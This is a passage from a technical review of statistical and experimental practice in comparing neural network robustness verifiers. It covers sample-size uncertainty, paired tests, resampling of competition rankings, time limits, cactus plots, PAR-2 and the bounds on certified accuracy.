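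That last problem matters less when the aim is to compare tools. A timeout leaves researchers uncertain about a network's true robustness, but it still counts as a result on the verifier's own curve, because the tool didn't prove the property in the time allowed.

A useful curve also needs far fewer than 200 radii. König used nine in a study of eight tools and 79 networks that took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year, and *FocusBranch* used four on most of its networks. Testing four radii need not take four times as much computation as testing one, because a proof of robustness at 3/255 also holds at 1/255 and 2/255, and a counterexample at 1/255 is also a counterexample at every larger radius. Researchers can skip those redundant runs if they only want the verified share, but not if they want the running time at each radius.

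Fitting a standard distribution to the critical radii of a small number of images may save more computation. For 11 of the 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution. With only about 100 images per network, though, the test could easily miss moderate departures from log-normality. Most of the networks they trained adversarially did not fit a log-normal distribution, which rules out this shortcut for many of the networks in verification benchmarks.

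A fine-grained curve takes too much computation to demand for every network, but that is a weak reason to report only one radius. Three or four radii, including at least one where the leading tools begin to fail, would reveal most large crossings between the tools' curves. If running every tool at those radii takes too long, researchers can still show how hard the chosen radius is by running a quick attack and a single round of bound propagation at several radii, as the ResNet proposers did.

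## Sample size and statistical uncertainty

Suppose tool A verifies 62 of 100 images and tool B verifies 56. If both tools are deterministic, the six-image difference on this set is certain. Uncertainty arises when someone uses the result to predict how the tools would do on other images, on other networks or, if the tools are not fully deterministic, in another run. These predictions have different sources of error, and a method that measures one source can miss the others.

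### Other images

Predictions about other images usually rely on the assumption that the tested images are a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. For a verifier, the population could be the 10,000 images in a test set or all the images that could have come from the same source.

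The first hundred images of a test set can be treated as a random sample if their stored order is unrelated to difficulty, even though they were not drawn at random. But papers that follow this convention all use the same sample, so they share its sampling error. Agreement among ten such papers therefore cannot replace testing on more images.

For a tool that verifies a share p̂ of n randomly drawn images, the Wilson interval has the end points

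[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If many researchers each drew a random sample and computed this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For 62 of 100 images, the centre is 61.6% and the half-width 9.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 52% to 71%. For 6,200 of 10,000, the half-width is about one point. If those 10,000 images are the whole test set, the 62% is exact for that set and the interval only concerns new images.

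Many authors use the simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which Miller also gives for yes-or-no scores. Its interval hardly differs from Wilson's when p̂ is near the middle of the range, but the formula fails when p̂ is close to 0 or 1. For a tool that verifies all 100 images, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

Neither formula accounts for an unrepresentative sample. For one MNIST network, GPUPoly's result on the first 500 images was 67.7%, with an interval of about 63% to 72%. Its result on the full test set was 74.1%, which is outside that interval.

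### Two tools on the same images

The Wilson intervals for A (52% to 71%) and B (46% to 65%) overlap widely, and a test that treats the two results as separate samples gives p = 0.39. But A and B ran on the same images. If an unlucky draw contains many hard images, both tools suffer, and most of that bad luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is

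Var(A − B) = [ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B) ] / n,

where the covariance is large if the tools tend to succeed on the same images. He recommends paired comparisons wherever two systems answer the same questions.

For solved-or-not results, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the images that both tools solve and those that neither solves, since they say nothing about which tool is better. If the tools were equally good, each remaining image would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test computes the probability p of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. A lead of six images can arise in different ways:

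| Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 6 | 0 | 38 | 0.03 |
| 52 | 10 | 4 | 34 | 0.18 |

For the first row, the probability that six tosses all come up the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. For the second, the probability that fourteen tosses split 10 to 4 or more unevenly is 2 × 1,471/16,384 = 0.18. The first result is fairly good evidence that A would also lead on other images, and the second is weak evidence.

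Most tables show only the totals. With totals of 62 and 56 out of 100, p could be from 0.03 to 0.58, depending on how much the two sets of solved images overlap. Authors can remove this ambiguity by publishing the four counts in the table above, or the verdict for every instance.

Sometimes the totals alone show whether a lead is statistically significant. A split of five images to none gives p = 0.06, so a lead of fewer than six instances cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the benchmark. A lead of one always gives p = 1, because it is the most even split possible with an odd number of coin tosses. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), VeriNet tops the table of counterexamples with 228, ahead of MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN with 227 each, but this is no evidence that VeriNet is better at finding counterexamples. In the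 same report, α,β-CROWN solved 950 instances and MN-BaB 812. Even if the two tools had solved no instances in common, p would be about 0.001, provided the instances were independent.

A large p-value does not show that two tools are equally good, because the sample may simply be too small. Suppose only A can solve 5% of all images and only B can solve another 2%. Researchers would need about 600 images for an 80% chance of a significant result, so a comparison on 100 images would usually miss A's advantage. A confidence interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value alone. By the usual approximation, it runs from 1 to 11 percentage points in the first row of the table and from −1 to 13 in the second.

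Comparing many tools increases the chance of finding a false difference. Thirteen tools make 78 pairs, and if all the tools were equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level could produce up to four "significant" differences on average.

### Other networks

McNemar's test assumes that the instances are independent, but instances that share a network often succeed or fail together. König's comparison has 2,500 instances from 25 MNIST networks with ReLUs, with 100 images per network. Among the CPU-based tools, VeriNet solved 1,799 and nnenum 1,754. If we treat the instances as independent, McNemar's test gives p below 0.001 for any overlap between the two sets of solved instances that his counts allow, whereas the unpaired test gives 0.16.

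The error counts suggest that the instances are far from independent. Each network was tested on 100 images, and a tool that cannot load a network fails on all 100 for the same reason. On the MNIST networks, Neurify, which accepts only certain input formats, had exactly 1,000 errors that were neither timeouts nor memory failures, equal to the total number of images for ten networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks, four of the five CPU-based tools had exactly 1,400 such errors, equal to the total for fourteen networks. Counting one loading failure as 100 separate failures greatly overstates the evidence.

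A standard approximation for the effective number of independent instances is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of instances per network and ρ is the correlation between the results of two instances from the same network. With ρ = 0.1, König's 2,500 instances are worth about 230. With ρ = 1, they are worth 25.

Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage of text. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlations within each group. On one reading-comprehension test it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error, and on another it was only 10% larger, so the correction has to be estimated from the data. Another remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions rather than individual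 paraphrases.

The simplest check is to count networks instead of images. If VeriNet led on 15 of the 25 networks and nnenum on 10, p would be 0.42, and if the split were 20 to 5, it would be 0.004. König's tables do not give results for each network, so readers cannot tell from them which split is closer to the actual one. This does not matter to a reader who only wants to know how the tools would do on more images with the same 25 networks, because then only the images vary.

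Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their training seed. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images certified at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, much larger than the standard error of about five points from sampling 100 images.

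Le and Cao also compared each network's result on the first 50 images with its result on the other 50. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius they tried, so the differences came from the networks, not the choice of images. Testing more images on one of these networks would therefore provide little information about another. On a second data set, images of the Martian surface with and without frost, the standard deviations were smaller (5 to 12 points), and the correlation fell as low as 0.31. But with only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

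Le and Cao ran a single verifier, so their results don't show how much the gap between two verifiers varies across networks. The gap may vary less than one verifier's results do, since both verifiers are run on the same network. But two verifiers can differ only slightly on a network where nearly every image is easy to certify, and results for the ten networks ranged over 83 points. A comparison on one network trained with one seed is therefore a risky basis for a claim about networks of that kind.

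### Resampling a ranking

McNemar's test compares two tools on one set of instances, but a competition ranking adds up normalised scores from many benchmarks, and no simple formula gives its uncertainty. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but allows for it when the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, as it is for these rankings. Researchers who compare SAT solvers have their own statistical ranking methods.

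To bootstrap a ranking over instances, a program does the following:

1. For each benchmark, it draws as many instances as the benchmark has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. It recomputes every tool's points on the drawn instances, rescales them so that the best tool gets 100, and ranks the tools by their totals.
3. It repeats this several thousand times and reports how often each tool comes first, second and so on.

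The program uses the same drawn instances for every tool, which keeps the comparison paired. If a benchmark has several instances per network, the program should draw networks, each with all its instances.

This procedure estimates whether the ranking would hold for different instances from the same benchmarks. To estimate whether it would hold for different benchmarks, the program has to draw the benchmarks with replacement. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose there are ten benchmarks with several hundred instances each. On one of them, A scores 100 and B scores 70, and on each of the other nine, B scores 100 and A scores 98. A wins by 982 to 970. If the program draws only instances, A should stay first in nearly every round. If it draws benchmarks, 35% of the rounds (0.9¹⁰) don't include the benchmark on which A does better, and B wins all of those rounds.

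In 2026 α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck over 24 benchmarks, and 13.2 of those points came from Kaulen's benchmark. The lead is less than two standard errors if the difference between the two tools' scores has a standard deviation above about 7 points across benchmarks. That standard deviation can be calculated from the organisers' results for individual benchmarks, though not from the totals, so anyone could bootstrap the lead by resampling benchmarks.

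The percentages from a bootstrap over benchmarks need cautious interpretation because competition benchmarks are not a random sample. Kaulen and colleagues explain that participants proposed the benchmarks for 2025, and that a benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participating tools' teams voted for it. A result of 65% shows that A's first place depends heavily on which benchmarks are included, but it doesn't mean that A has a 65% chance of winning next year.

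### Other runs

Many verifiers are not fully deterministic. The most common random component is probably the PGD attack, which usually starts from random points. *SoundnessBench*, whose networks contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, tested the effect of this randomness by running α,β-CROWN with five different seeds on two networks. On the first network, every verdict was the same for all five seeds, but on the second, the share of hidden counterexamples that the tool found ranged from 55.6% to 66.7%. The benchmark has at most ten such instances per network, so these percentages must mean five of nine and six of nine, a difference of one instance.

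Other tools use randomness in the proof search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents Oliva, a tool that first explores the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. Because this greedy order can keep the search in the wrong branch, a second version of Oliva uses ideas from simulated annealing, which sometimes makes a random move instead of the one that looks best. The order of exploration matters most when a counterexample exists, because finding one ends the search.

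Parallel programs can behave differently from run to run even with a fixed seed. Bak and colleagues report that in 2021 Marabou ran a commercial optimiser on some of its processor cores and its own proof procedure on the rest. In such a design, small timing differences can change which method finishes first. When several cores share one search, timing can also change which subproblem each core takes next, and so the total amount of work.

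Timing noise can change a verdict only if the tool finishes close to the time limit. Suppose a tool's running time on an instance averages 299 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, and the limit is 300 seconds. The tool will solve the instance in a little over half of its runs. The 2021 competition rules allowed for timing noise by treating running times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, and all times below one second as one second. Those rules affected only the speed bonus, not whether an instance near the limit counted as solved. Such instances may be rare, however. Le and Cao chose their five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN solved few further instances after that point in the 2025 competition.

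Instances that a tool always solves or never solves add nothing to the variation between runs. If four instances each have a 50% chance of success, the total has a standard deviation of one instance. That is small compared with the sampling error in generalizing to other images, which is about five images in the example of 62 out of 100. But for a claim about the fixed set, the variation between runs is the only statistical error, and it can reverse a lead of one or two instances.

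### What authors report

Few comparisons of verifiers seem to report any of these quantities. König's study gives no confidence intervals, significance tests or repeated runs, and the competition rules for 2021 and 2025 mention none of them. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) reports figures such as 6.79 ± 1.90, but these describe search depth, not the uncertainty of the comparison. On one property, its method solved 32 of 34 networks within the limit and the older method solved 30. That difference cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

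No survey seems to have measured how often verifier comparisons include confidence intervals or statistical tests. The closest is Le and Cao's check of 11 papers on improving certified robustness, which compare ways of building networks rather than verifiers. None of the 11 gave a confidence interval. Their largest gains ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, and Le and Cao argue that such gains are unconvincing when the training seed alone can produce a standard deviation of 28.9. That comparison is not quite fair, because they measured the deviation on networks with ordinary training, and networks trained for robustness may vary less from seed to seed.

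*On Symmetry and Quantification* (2021), from a neighbouring field, is a better example to follow. It compares four verifiers for distributed protocols, the rules by which networked computers coordinate. Its main table uses one fixed seed, but an appendix reports every experiment repeated with ten seeds, giving the number of successful runs and the mean and standard deviation of the running time for each tool and protocol.

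Repeating a study as large as König's ten times would be hard to justify. Authors could instead repeat only the instances that finished close to the time limit or that a random attack decided, plus a small random sample of the others to catch surprises. Intervals and paired tests need no further runs, since they use existing verdicts.

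## Time limits, running times and cactus plots

A verifier that uses branch and bound can keep splitting a hard problem for days, so every comparison needs a time limit, which is the longest that a tool may work on one instance. The total budget is the time available for all the runs together. In the worst case, comparing five tools on 100 instances with a five-minute limit takes nearly 42 hours.

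Much of that time can go to instances that no tool solves. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced NeuralSAT and compared it with four other verifiers on 683 instances. Of these, 94 were not solved by any tool in their study or in the 2022 competition. At 900 seconds each, these could take 23.5 hours per tool, and they ran everything three times to get a median.

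### The six-hour cap

In VNN-COMP 2021, the team that proposed a benchmark also chose its time limits, which could differ between instances. The organisers capped the total at six hours per benchmark. Bak and colleagues give the examples of six instances with an hour each and 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. Several benchmarks used almost exactly the full six hours.

| Benchmark | Instances and limits | Total |
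|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 × 116 s | 24 s under 6 h |
| OVAL21 | 30 × 12 min | 6 h |
| eran | 72 × 5 min | 6 h |
| cifar10_resnet | 72 × 5 min | 6 h |
| mnistfc | 30 × 2 min and 60 × 5 min | 6 h |

Bak and colleagues say they chose a time limit of 116 seconds for ACAS Xu to fit under the cap. In the original work on the ACAS Xu properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

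### Reading a cactus plot

A comparison with a limit of 300 seconds also contains results for every shorter limit, because anyone with the running times can count how many instances a tool solved within 10 seconds or within 60. A cactus plot shows all these counts at once. It plots the running times of the instances that a tool solved, sorted from shortest to longest. If the tenth time is 4 seconds, the curve passes through the point for ten instances and 4 seconds. Timeouts don't appear, so the curve ends at the number of instances that the tool solved. Many papers put the number of instances on the horizontal axis and the time on the vertical axis, so a better tool's curve is lower and extends further to the right. If the axes are swapped, a better tool's curve is higher.

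Suppose tool A solves three of four instances in 1 second each and never solves the fourth, while tool B solves all four in 50 seconds each. A's curve is flat at 1 second and ends at three instances, and B's is flat at 50 seconds and ends at four. With a 10-second limit, A leads 3 to 0, but with a 100-second limit, B leads 4 to 3. A table for a single limit would show only one of these results.

The curves also cross in the cactus plot in *PEREGRiNN*, which covers 300 test cases. At very short limits, Neurify proved far more properties than any other tool. For the first 150 or so proofs, nnenum was slower than Neurify but faster than PEREGRiNN and Venus, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Beyond that, PEREGRiNN led. At the 300-second limit, PEREGRiNN had 206 proofs, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125. Neurify is therefore the better choice on problems like these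 when only a fraction of a second is available for each image, although it came fourth in the final count.

The paper argues that PEREGRiNN is less sensitive to the peculiarities of individual cases, and that this will probably help on unknown networks. The plot is weak evidence for that prediction because all the cases come from three MNIST networks and 50 images.

The running times listed in the paper's appendix help explain why Marabou came last. On the smallest network at the smaller radius, Marabou took at least about 40 seconds per instance, while Neurify often finished in 0.01 seconds. With a 30-second limit, Marabou would have solved none of these instances, however easy. Its minimum time rises to about 82 seconds on the next larger network, so most of it is probably spent on preparatory work on the network rather than the start-up overhead that VNN-COMP corrected for in 2021. The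 appendix also records timeouts at 600 seconds, not 300, and includes instances that PEREGRiNN solved after 377 and 467 seconds, so it is unclear which limit the published counts refer to.

When a tool adjusts its strategy to the time limit, the left part of its curve from runs with a long limit can understate what it would achieve with a short one. VNN-COMP gives each tool its time limit, and some tools adjust their strategy to it. In 2021, α,β-CROWN could use a mixed-integer solver to tighten the bounds of as many neurons as the time limit allowed before it began branch and bound. With a limit of 30 seconds instead of 300, it would spend less time on that step, and it might solve an instance in 25 seconds that took 100 seconds under the longer limit.

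### Which instances the tools solved

A cactus plot doesn't show which instances each tool solved. Suppose two tools each solve 50 of 100 instances, with the same sorted running times. Their curves are identical whether they solve the same 50 instances or have none in common. Running both tools would solve 50 instances in the first case and all 100 in the second.

Kaulen and colleagues report running times for individual instances from the 2025 competition, where each of two tools solved SoundnessBench instances that the other did not. The first tool proved the properties of instances 24, 25 and 28 in under 10 seconds each, while the second solved none of the three. The second tool proved the properties of instances 29 and 37 in about 16 seconds each, and the first solved neither.

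For the same reason, the gap between two curves does not show how much faster one tool is on any particular instance. The tenth-fastest instance for one tool may be a different problem from the tenth-fastest for another. In the *PEREGRiNN* appendix, nnenum solved one instance in 0.02 seconds that took PEREGRiNN 28 seconds, but timed out on another that PEREGRiNN solved in 46 seconds. A scatter plot, with one point per instance and one tool's time on each axis, shows both kinds of case. Authors who compare too many tools for scatter plots can publish the table of running times instead.

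### Mean running times

Authors often reduce the running times to one average, and then have to decide how to treat the instances that a tool didn't solve. The simplest option is to leave them out. In the example with four instances, this gives A a mean time of 1 second and B a mean of 50 seconds, although B solved all four and A did not.

This average is biased because the missing times belong to the instances on which the tool would have taken longest, so each failure leaves a long running time out of the average. A tool that solved a single easy instance in 0.1 seconds and failed on all the others would have a lower mean than either A or B.

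Comparing two tools only on the instances that both solved removes the advantage a tool gains by failing on hard problems, but it also discards the instances on which the tools differ most. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* compares a new way of splitting the input region with an older one, with a limit of three hours per run. For one ACAS Xu property, both methods solved 30 of the 34 networks, and on those 30 the new method took 87% as long as the old one. On all 34 networks, it took 56% as long. The 56% figure reflects the two networks that only the new method solved, but it also depends on the time limit. If neither method solved any more networks, a longer limit would move the figure towards 50%, because the new method timed out on two networks and the old one on four.

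A timeout shows only that the true running time is longer than the limit. The same paper correctly gives the time ratio as less than 0.682 for a property on which only the older method timed out. For another property, it gives a ratio of 1.0 (marked as involving timeouts) only because both methods reached the three-hour limit.

Including timeouts in average running times can also reverse which tool appears faster. *PEREGRiNN* describes its tool as 1.4 times faster than Neurify on average, but in the appendix, Neurify often took 0.01 seconds on instances where PEREGRiNN took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and sometimes much longer. The average can favour PEREGRiNN only because Neurify timed out more often, so the reported speedup mostly reflects that PEREGRiNN solved more instances.

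### PAR-2

PAR-2, a measure common in competitions between SAT solvers, includes every instance and counts each unsolved one as twice the time limit. For n instances and a limit L,

PAR-2 = (sum of running times on solved instances + 2L × number of unsolved instances) / n.

At a limit of 100 seconds, A scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 200)/4 = 50.75 seconds and B scores 50, so B comes out slightly ahead. The result changes with the limit:

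| Limit | Solved by A | Solved by B | PAR-2 for A | PAR-2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 | 0 | 5.75 s | 20 s |
| 60 s | 3 | 4 | 30.75 s | 50 s |
| 100 s | 3 | 4 | 50.75 s | 50 s |
| 1,000 s | 3 | 4 | 500.75 s | 50 s |

With a 60-second limit, A has the better PAR-2 even though B solves more instances. B has the better PAR-2 only when the limit exceeds 98.5 seconds. PAR-2 therefore removes the bias of averaging only over solved instances, but the ranking still depends on the time limit.

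The choice of a factor of two can also change which tool ranks first. The paper on VeriStable, a successor to NeuralSAT, tested several versions of the tool on 51 hard instances with a limit of 900 seconds. A version with parallel search solved 14 instances, and a version that also restarted its search from time to time solved 17. The paper's average times, which appear to count a timeout as 900 seconds, are 713 seconds without restarts and 741 with them. Counting each timeout as 1,800 seconds instead gives a PAR-2 of 1,366 seconds without restarts and 1,341 with them, which reverses the order. Over solved instances alone, the means are about 220 and 423 seconds. Reporting only these two means would suggest that restarts made the tool almost twice as slow, even though it solved three more instances with them.

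None of these averages is needed to show how many instances a tool solves at a given time limit. PAR-2 is most useful for combining solved instances and speed in one number, as long as the paper also reports the time limit and the number of timeouts.

### Limits recalibrated on another machine

Duong and colleagues used four benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022 but ran the tools on their own machine. They report that the competition's time limits ranged from 120 seconds to more than 12 minutes. They tried other limits and settled on 900 seconds for those benchmarks and 1,800 seconds for their new benchmark, CIFAR_GDVB. They justify these limits on the grounds that they allowed the tools to perform as well as they had in the competition. The VeriStable paper used the same approach and settled on 900 seconds for all its benchmarks, including the new MNIST_GDVB.

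This calibration matters because a time limit that is reasonable on a fast machine may be too short on a slow one, and authors could make rival tools look bad by stopping them too early. If the older tools perform about as well as they did in the competition, the authors have probably avoided this problem.

But more than one time limit can match the old scores. Le and Cao observed that α,β-CROWN solved few further instances after five minutes in the 2025 competition. If the older tools solve nearly everything they can within 10 minutes, then limits of 10, 15 and 30 minutes will all reproduce their scores. The authors can still choose among these limits, and they can see how their own tool does at each. NeuralSAT had no 2022 score to constrain the choice.

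A uniform limit also affects some benchmarks more than others. If ACAS Xu still had its 116-second limit in 2022, the new limit is almost eight times as long, while a benchmark with a 12-minute limit gained only three minutes. This change helps tools that make slow but steady progress on small networks.

The calibration is least informative about the new benchmarks, since they have no competition scores. VeriStable placed first with 4,536 points to α,β-CROWN's 4,453, and 80 of the 83 points between them came from one of these benchmarks, MNIST_GDVB. The authors had built it by removing every problem that α,β-CROWN or another rival, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds, so those two tools would score about zero at a 200-second limit. At 900 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved 40 instances and VeriStable 48. Results at longer limits would show whether α,β-CROWN catches up.

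For these reasons, the calibration reasonably protects rivals from unfair treatment on the old benchmarks, but it is not neutral in general. The NeuralSAT paper plots sorted running times for two versions of NeuralSAT, but for the rivals it gives only the counts at the final limit. Cactus plots for all the tools would have let readers check how much the choice of limit mattered.

### Practical use or the experimenter's budget

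Most time limits in recent work are between five minutes (Le and Cao) and half an hour (CIFAR_GDVB), although Bosman and colleagues allowed one CPU hour per query. The 2019 paper on shadow prices used a limit of three hours and noted that Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, had used four.

The same number of seconds can be a different limit depending on whether it counts CPU time or wall-clock time. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems in C code, most of them implementations of neural networks or their parts. They allowed 900 seconds of CPU time, 15 GB of memory and four cores per problem, to replicate the conditions of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. CPU time is summed across cores, so a tool that keeps all four busy reaches the limit after 225 seconds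 of wall-clock time.

The results also show that a longer limit would help some tools much more than others. UAutomizer timed out on 754 problems, and more time might have helped it on any of those. 2LS timed out on only four but returned "unknown" on 894, which tools often do when they meet an unsupported mathematical function, so more time would hardly have changed its score. ESBMC ran out of time on 539 problems and out of memory on 211. Manino and colleagues report these outcomes separately, so readers can see how much the time limit could have affected each tool.

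Ideally, a time limit would reflect how long users can wait, but users differ too much for a single limit, such as five minutes, to suit them all. A company that certifies one aircraft controller might accept a run of several days. A team that wants to check 10,000 images in a day, one at a time on a single machine, has less than nine seconds for each.

Longer time limits leave room for fewer instances, so the experimenter's budget is a legitimate constraint on them. Under the 2021 cap, a benchmark with one-hour limits could have only six instances. The difference between two tools would then reach the 0.05 level in the previous section's paired test only if one tool solved all six and the other solved none. Longer limits also tend to bring diminishing returns, because in the worst case doubling the time lets branch and bound handle only one more undecided ReLU.

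Short time limits, however, can hide the value of techniques that help only on longer runs. NeuralSAT restarts its search after 50 seconds or 300 branches and keeps what it has learned. On CIFAR_GDVB, restarts raised the number of solved instances from 38 to 58 out of 60, but the curves with and without restarts were about the same for the ten fastest instances. A comparison with a short limit could have led NeuralSAT's developers to drop a feature that accounted for a third of the instances it solved on this benchmark. If most comparisons use a five-minute limit, developers also have little reason to work on methods that need an hour.

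Authors can serve several kinds of user by running the tools once, at the longest practical limit, and also reporting how many instances each tool solved within shorter limits. A run at 1,000 seconds also provides the counts at 10 and 100 seconds. For tools that plan around their limit, a few extra runs at 10 seconds would show how much the counts from the long run understate their performance at that limit. Running 100 instances at 10 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes per tool.

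## Unknown and timed-out results in certified accuracy

Whatever the time limit, a verifier usually leaves some images undecided. Papers on robust networks mostly report certified accuracy, which counts such an image as a failure, just like an image with a counterexample. If "refuted" means that the network classifies an image correctly but a verifier or an attack finds a counterexample, every test image belongs to exactly one of four groups:

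certified share + refuted share + unknown share + misclassified share = 1.

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and that are in fact robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. This includes all the certified images, none of the refuted or misclassified ones, and an unknown part of the undecided ones. Therefore

certified share ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified share + unknown share.

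The upper limit on robust accuracy is the accuracy under attack, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also states that certified accuracy underestimates robustness and attacks overestimate it.

### Six networks and 2,994 timeouts

Kaulen's runs of α,β-CROWN on the six networks from Challenging Certified Training show how far apart the two limits can be. Ladner and colleagues report the first three columns of percentages below, each based on 10,000 test images. The last two are calculated by subtraction, assuming that verification never timed out on a misclassified image.

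| Network | Classified correctly | Certified | Timed out | Refuted | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.92 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.76 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.36 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.82 | 34.60–35.92 |
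| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 11.04 | 27.81–30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 9.53 | 28.35–32.36 |

These ranges are not confidence intervals. If α,β-CROWN's answers are correct, the true value for these 10,000 images is certain to lie inside them.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results do not settle which of the two networks is more robust. CNN-7 leads by 5.8 points in certified accuracy, but the wide network leads by 2.0 points in accuracy under attack. If the same fraction of timed-out images is truly robust for both networks, the wide network is more robust when that fraction is above 74%. Among the correctly classified images that α,β-CROWN decided, about 85% were robust for each network, but the timed-out images are harder, so their fraction may be quite different.

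The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, but there is less doubt about the order. As long as both networks in a pair have the same fraction, CNN-7 stays ahead at 8/255 and the wide network stays ahead on TinyImageNet.

A longer time limit would narrow the ranges, but the 2,994 timeouts already took about 832 hours at 1,000 seconds each, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

### Robustness, verifier and time in one number

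Certified accuracy equals the true robust accuracy minus the share of images that are robust but unproven. True robust accuracy depends only on the network and the images, but the unproven share also depends on the verifier and the time allowed. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a fragile network, a weak verifier or a short time limit.

The second term can be very large. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports results for networks trained in eight ways and certified with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, at 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one network trained on PGD attacks had an accuracy under attack of 72.41%, the second highest of the eight and almost level with the first, but its certified accuracy is listed as about zero. MN-BaB was run on only ten images for this network and certified none of them, which by the Wilson formula is compatible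 with a certification rate of up to 28%. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anything up to 72%.

Most of the other networks came from certified training, a family of methods that make a network easier to prove robust. The simplest is IBP (interval bound propagation), which trains the network on the worst case that interval bounds allow. The IBP network had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy under attack of 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 percentage points.

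Some networks are harder to verify than others largely because more of their ReLUs could receive inputs of either sign within the perturbation region. Branch and bound may have to split on each such ReLU. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) reports that, according to interval bounds, these made up 1.2% of ReLUs after IBP training and 65.5% after PGD training, for networks at the same radius. The PGD network can therefore be far harder to verify without being any less robust.

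### Training methods certified with different verifiers

Mao and colleagues criticize papers on certified training for often quoting competing methods' published figures, although the verifier and time budget differ. The paper by Müller, Eckert and colleagues is useful for measuring the effect because it compares methods both using published figures and using the same verifier. It introduces SABR, a training method that computes interval bounds over only a small part of the perturbation region. The main table compares SABR, certified with MN-BaB, with published figures for older methods. The figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to IBP, came from plain interval bounds. An appendix certifies the available networks with MN-BaB. The percentages are for CIFAR-10.

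| Method and radius | Certified, main table | Certified, appendix | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 53.97 | 58.19 | 59.58 |
| COLT, 2/255 | 60.5 | 61.02 | 66.17 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 62.84 | 62.57 | 65.76 |
| IBP, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.30 | 35.43 |
| SABR, 8/255 | 35.13 | 35.25 | 35.70 |

When the same verifier is used for both, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy at 2/255 shrinks from 8.9 points to 4.4. At 8/255, SABR goes from slightly ahead of IBP to behind it by an even smaller margin, although it still classifies about 3% more of the unperturbed images correctly. The verifier may not explain the whole change, because the published CROWN-IBP network did not match its reported accuracy and SABR's figures differ slightly between the two tables.

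The accuracy-under-attack column shows which of these rankings a better verifier could still reverse. CROWN-IBP's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 59.58%, which is below SABR's certified 62.57%, so SABR's network is more robust at 2/255. Müller, Eckert and colleagues make this argument. It does not show that SABR's network is more robust than that of COLT, an older method that combines attacks with bounds, because the true robust accuracy of COLT's network could be as high as 66.17%.

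The verifier can also change which training settings look best. SABR has a setting λ, the size of the region it bounds during training relative to the full perturbation region. At λ = 1, SABR is the same as IBP, and three verifiers of increasing precision gave nearly the same certified accuracy. As λ decreased, the accuracy certified by interval bounds fell quickly, while the accuracy certified by MN-BaB at first rose. A researcher using only interval bounds would have concluded that bounding a smaller region, SABR's central idea, made networks worse.

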